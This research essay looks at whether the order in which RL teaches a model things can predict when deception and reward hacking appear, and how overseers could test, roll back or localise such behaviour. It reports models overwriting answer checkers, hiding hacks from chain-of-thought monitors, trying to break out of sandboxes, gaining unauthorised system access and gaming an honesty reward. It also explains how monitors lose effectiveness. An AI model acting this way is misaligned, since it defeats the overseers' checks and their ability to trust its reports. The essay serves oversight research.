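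They also found exploitation only on hard problems. When the model can often solve a problem honestly, the judge rewards many of its other responses, so fooling the judge brings little or no advantage. Each accepted trick had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems. If the same is true of more sophisticated deception, task difficulty could affect when it spreads as much as its complexity does.

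The tricks are reward hacking, and there is no evidence that the model represented what the judge believed. Lyu and colleagues knew all 14 patterns and could count them automatically. But developers would have to recognise a deceptive strategy in the starting model before they could calculate its exposure, and it might appear in perhaps one response out of many thousands. With batches of 256 responses, a strategy that occurs in 0.1% of responses appears in fewer than a quarter of training steps.

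### When the starting measurements stop working

Exposure predicted which pattern spread first but not what happened later. In four two-pattern runs, the pattern that spread first had the lower acceptance rate, and in three of those runs the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. If the judge accepts the first pattern 61% of the time, the average reward is also close to 61% once nearly every response uses that pattern, so it has no advantage left. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time is then about 29 points above the average, so it can take over if the model still produces it.

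In the fourth run, the winning pattern stayed because the model had stopped producing the better one. An early lead can therefore persist just because the alternatives have disappeared, which gives premise 4 some support that doesn't depend on simplicity. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the growing lead of whatever starts out common as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two similar methods put nearly all of a model's probability on one strategy for each problem. They also propose an index of how similar the updates from different responses are. It rose above its alarm level well before accuracy collapsed, so it can warn that one strategy is taking over, but it doesn't identify which.

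Sometimes the starting model gives no useful forecast. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied traits that pass from a judge to a model through the judge's scores. Across nine conditions, none of six measurements of the starting model reliably ranked how much of a trait would transfer, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.27. In one condition, the relationship between the judge's scores and the trait changed from negative to positive during training, so a forecast that assumed a constant *D* would have had the wrong sign.

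Measurements from early in a training run might predict better. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the main changes to a model's weights follow a nearly straight line during reinforcement learning. They extended the line from a short early period and reproduced over 96% of the reasoning performance of full training. This doesn't show whether the extrapolated models would also have the same unwanted traits, because a small error in the weights might have little effect on maths scores but a large effect on a behaviour that appears in one response out of a thousand.

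### What is left for simplicity

Reward can't distinguish between motives that earn the same amount of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that all do as well as possible in training. If two of them produce equally good behaviour, the difference in *D* between them is zero. With multiplicative updates, a motive that starts 20 times as common as another stays 20 times as common, even if both spread at the expense of everything else. With softmax gradients, its lead grows. The starting frequencies then determine the outcome, and simplicity may help to explain those frequencies.

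A model can also pick up a trait from the model that wrote its training data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired through supervised fine-tuning, including a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Much of this trait came from the older model that had written the training responses. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. Ranking behaviours by simplicity would not show a developer that the trait came from the older model.

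Developers don't need simplicity to estimate a behaviour's starting frequency when they can measure it directly. Simplicity may be more useful for strategies too rare to count, since a model is presumably less likely to produce a plan with many steps by chance than a short one. But nobody has shown how to convert a strategy's complexity into a frequency, and pretraining can make some complicated strategies common.

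How widely a strategy applies may matter more than how short it is. *Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model, compares reward-seeking with behaviours that score well without reasoning about reward. Reasoning about reward can help in every kind of task, whereas a narrow heuristic helps in only a few. In the model, increasing task diversity can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line when diversity and starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold cut in starting probability requires multiplying diversity by about the same factor.

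A commenter on the post points out that this depends on an update in one task carrying over to others. The commenter adds that explicit reasoning about reward might also help a model find better ways to earn it, so that the advantage of such reasoning grows with practice. Either effect could contribute to the rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, but they did not measure how often reward-seeking occurred at the start or how much more reward it earned, so their results can't confirm the explanation.

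Simplicity also affects how a model behaves in situations where it was never rewarded during training. In the mazes built by Brown and Young, agents' choices among unfamiliar objects depended partly on which features were easiest to learn. A forecast based on reward and frequency can't predict those choices, because it covers only behaviours that researchers have already defined and counted. If a model has learned to mislead a grader on coding problems, such a forecast could estimate how common the behaviour will become on similar problems. But to predict whether the model will also mislead its users, a developer would need to know which features of the situation the model relies on.

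## How overseers could use the order of learning

Even a rough forecast could help the people who oversee training, whether at the developer or an outside evaluator. They could use the order of learning to decide when to test a model, to correct its goals before it can hide them, or to influence what it learns first. These uses depend on different parts of the original argument.

| Use | What has to be true |
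|---|---|
| Deciding when to test | The order repeats in large language models, and the time before deception appears is roughly predictable (premises 1 and 2, and the timing claim in premise 4) |
| Correcting a model early | For a while the model has faulty goals but can't hide them, and early corrections last (both claims in premise 4) |
| Shaping what it learns first | Early learning affects what the model relies on later (the persistence claim in premise 4) |

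Premise 3, that proxy heuristics are simpler than deceptive strategies, matters less here. If deception had followed the same warning sign in 20 earlier runs, an overseer could use that sign without knowing which behaviour was simpler. Without earlier runs, the overseer would have to predict the order from something else, such as a measure of simplicity or a trait's starting frequency and reward.

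### How often to test

Suppose a developer wants to catch a behaviour within *W* training steps of its onset. If a test always detects the behaviour and gives its result at once, the tests can be up to *W* steps apart, because a behaviour that begins just after one test will be *W* steps old at the next. A forecast affects only when testing has to start and, if the developer trusts it enough, when testing can stop, not how far apart the tests can be.

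Nobody has measured when strategic deception typically begins, but *Steering RL Training* reports a figure for reward hacking. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small model, could earn reward on programming problems by overwriting the function that checked its answers. The model learned to do this in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 training steps.

Suppose a developer expects hacking to begin at step 90 in the next run, with a standard deviation of 10 steps, and wants to catch it within 20 steps. If onsets follow a normal distribution, the chance that hacking begins before step 60 is only about 1 in 740. The first test can therefore wait until step 80, when any hacking that began after step 60 will have lasted at most 20 steps. Further tests at steps 100 and 120 cover every onset up to step 120.

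Testing every 20 steps throughout a run of 1,000 steps would take 50 tests. The forecast reduces that to three only if the developer can stop testing at step 120. If the model hasn't hacked by then, the forecast may have been wrong for this run, and a developer who can't rule that out has to keep testing to the end. That takes 47 tests in all, only three fewer than testing without the forecast.

If the standard deviation were 30 steps, the plausible range would begin at step 0, so the forecast would save nothing. An error that large is easy to make, since Howe more than doubled the gap before induction just by halving the learning rate.

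The less reliable a test is, the more often overseers have to run it. If each test detects the behaviour half the time, five tests will catch it 97% of the time, so catching it within 20 steps at that rate requires a test every four steps. This assumes that the tests fail independently. A model that recognises the test and behaves well will probably pass all five, so extra tests would add little.

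Rare behaviour also takes many samples to find. A developer needs about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of responses. The full belief test used 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 checkpoint, so running it 47 times would take 1,692 copies. Developers would probably have to run a test that needs less compute most of the time and save the belief test for checkpoints that look suspicious.

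### Correcting a model before it can hide its goals

Wheaton's argument about the order of abilities leads to several proposals for training:

- From the start, include examples that make the model fail, since many of these should distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one. They could help the model understand the objective sooner and delay the point at which it becomes strongly goal-directed.
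- Teach the objective early, for instance by explaining it in the prompt.
- Delay training that rewards long-term planning or giving up something in one episode for a gain in another.
- Choose objectives such as following instructions within ethical limits, which don't require the model to maximise anything.

In simple games, minimax-regret training can find distinguishing examples automatically. With language models, people usually have to design them. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* warns that training a model on honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, might make it better at recognising tests. This is a reason to use such examples early, before the model has learned what a test is, although it may already have learned that in pretraining.

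Explaining the objective takes very little work, but it may not help much if the reward contradicts the explanation. Delaying long tasks would give overseers time to check whether a model will sacrifice reward in one episode for more in the next. This is the most expensive proposal, because a model that can carry out long projects is worth more to a developer.

Some real training tasks reward cheating, which is the opposite of what Wheaton wants. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long freeze, starting in April, on changes to the company's reinforcement learning tasks. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

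To test the effects of such environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence for fixing hackable environments before training models on them. The experiment doesn't test Wheaton's claim about order, because it changed what the model trained on and not the sequence.

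### Describing the evaluator

Overseers could also try to make the intended behaviour the simplest explanation of the feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest that simplicity bias may already correct some mistakes in feedback. If a pretrained model has a clear concept of honesty, "be honest" may be a simpler explanation than "be honest except in these forty cases". They cite Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors.

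Systematic mistakes are harder to correct this way. If raters usually prefer answers that agree with them, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that fits much of the feedback, so simplicity bias would favour that rule. To address this, evaluation-conditioned training adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the training data and hopes the model behaves accordingly.

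In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge the answer. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*:

| User's answer | Reward for "incorrect" | Reward for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | *s* |
| Right | 0 | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger |

During training, the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, varied from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values were spread evenly, they averaged 1, so a model that couldn't see *s* would earn as much by always agreeing as by doing the sum. A model that could see *s* would earn more by contradicting wrong answers whenever *s* was below 1. For the final test, Harris and colleagues described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, outside the training range.

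| Training | Agreed with a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct descriptions combines six runs that learned to follow the descriptions with three that remained sycophantic, like the original model.

In the second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a model on political articles, each written from one of four partisan viewpoints. When they then asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases if its training prompts had named the viewpoint, and in 49.8% if they hadn't. The original model scored 82.0%, so naming the viewpoint only reduced the damage from biased training data, though the original model also refused more often. The AI judge came from the same family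 as the model that wrote the articles, which could have affected the scores.

These results suggest that labels can help, but they support the argument from simplicity only indirectly, because neither experiment tracked which rule the models learned first. The method also risks encouraging deception, because it trains a model to do what a described evaluator wants, which is close to what the belief test measures as reward-seeking. If a capable model believed that its real evaluator was more gullible than the one described, it might act on that belief instead of the description.

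### Learning a hack in removable parameters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that changes where a model learns a behaviour. GRAFT freezes a pretrained model's weights and adds two sets of new neurons, called "retain" and "forget". During training, an automated monitor checks each attempt. If it flags a hack, training updates only the forget neurons, at double strength. Otherwise, training updates both sets. The developer deletes the forget neurons at the end. To keep the model useful without them, training also includes separate "anchor" tasks on which the retain neurons work without the forget neurons.

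The monitor never changes the reward, so a model gets no more reward for a hack the monitor misses than for one it catches. This matters because an ordinary penalty can move a model from one kind of cheating to another.

Ward and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an 8-billion-parameter model and a number puzzle. The model had to reach a target by combining the given numbers, using each once. It also returned the program that checked its solution, so it could make the checker accept anything, remove the rule about using each number once, or switch to an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first of these hacks.

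With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the checker but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. The monitor would have flagged none of them, so a developer might have concluded that the model was honest. With GRAFT, the complete model replaced the checker in up to 38% of attempts, but it hardly hacked after Ward and colleagues deleted the forget neurons. On a version of the puzzle that left no way to cheat, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning.

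Part of their explanation depends on what the model learns first. Once the model was earning reward by replacing the checker, the other hacks offered less advantage and didn't spread. An easily detected hack can therefore keep a hidden one from developing, as long as nobody penalises the detectable one. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some toy tasks where the model kept trying undetectable hacks throughout training.

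Ward and colleagues also tried a version without reinforcement learning, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work. Half of the records contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the resulting model never did, while a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, the first model's advantage over the second was unclear. The team trained only one model with each method.

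GRAFT often does worse at the intended task than a penalty does, partly because the forget neurons may learn useful skills that are lost when those neurons are removed. In two of the six toy tasks, performance fell almost to zero without the anchor tasks. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors with known blind spots, in settings that Ward and colleagues chose because penalties fail there. To use GRAFT against deception, developers would still need a monitor that detects some examples of it, and the forget neurons would have to capture the undetected kinds too.

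### When a penalty hides the warning signs

Penalties can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

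If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks, even though the total had risen. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to mention them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

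Anthropic has made a similar mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that a technical error exposed the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the reward function in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. Commenters disagree about whether this had any effect. One points out that the affected tasks involved office work, computer use and some science problems, where only the result should count. Another replies that the grader might still have penalised a stated plan to cheat. Neither cites a comparison run like Google's.

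The post suggests checking 100 random samples of what the grader actually receives. If 8% of samples contain the reasoning, the check has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

### Why early results go out of date

A detector can become less useful even if it works as well as before on each kind of behaviour. Suppose it catches 90% of crude hacks and 10% of subtle ones. Early in training, the model hacks in 10% of its attempts and 95% of those hacks are crude, so the detector flags 8.6% of attempts. Later, the model hacks in 30% of attempts but only 5% of those hacks are crude, so the detector flags 4.2% of attempts, about half the earlier rate, even though hacking has tripled.

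Training against the detector speeds up this change, because it gives subtle hacks a reward advantage. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor useful at the start of training may miss hacks later for this reason. A detector can also fail without this pressure if the model starts to represent the behaviour differently, as happened with the concealment features in Hoffend's model organism between stages. Overseers therefore need to keep checking a detector against new examples that they have labelled without using it.

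A clean early checkpoint has the same weakness. If none of 3,000 responses is deceptive, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. Even a trait that rare can spread to most of the model's outputs if training rewards it. The model may also have later gained an ability it lacked at the early checkpoint.

Tests can miss serious problems even when run just before release. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

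### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

When a warning appears in time, a developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't relearn these habits.

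This is a practical use of the order of learning, although Anthropic acted on observed behaviour, not a forecast. Changing the environments was essential because an earlier checkpoint may still show the behaviour occasionally, and the behaviour will return if the reward still favours it. For example, if a rollback cuts a trait from 10% of outputs to 1%, a reward advantage of 0.2 with multiplicative updates brings it back to 10% after 12 units of time.

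The notes to the reviewer were also unusually easy to spot. If Anthropic had penalised the notes instead of going back, the model might have stopped writing them and kept trying to please a reviewer.

To find the checkpoint where a behaviour first appears, a developer can test the one halfway through the run, then the one halfway through whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to search 50 checkpoints. The search works only if the behaviour stays once it has appeared. Olmo 3's remarks about being in a test appeared, disappeared and then reappeared, so this search could have picked the wrong checkpoint.

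### Who can inspect the checkpoints

Anyone can test models whose developers publish their checkpoints. vigji did the Olmo 3 replication during a training course, then published the code, documents and outputs. Comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning can show that something changed, but not the step at which the change began.

Outsiders need the developer's permission to study the strongest models. Evaluators have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, so a dangerous checkpoint could do harm even if it is never released.

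Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Those redactions can be extensive. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but similar redactions to a study of deception could remove the step numbers and training details that other researchers would need to test a forecast.

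In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's project is closer to what a forecaster would need. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months assessing models throughout training, testing and internal use. Among other things, the team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining oversight, and whether anyone could detect the models' reasoning about doing so.

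The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with his offer of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. By December 4, Apollo was warning that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).
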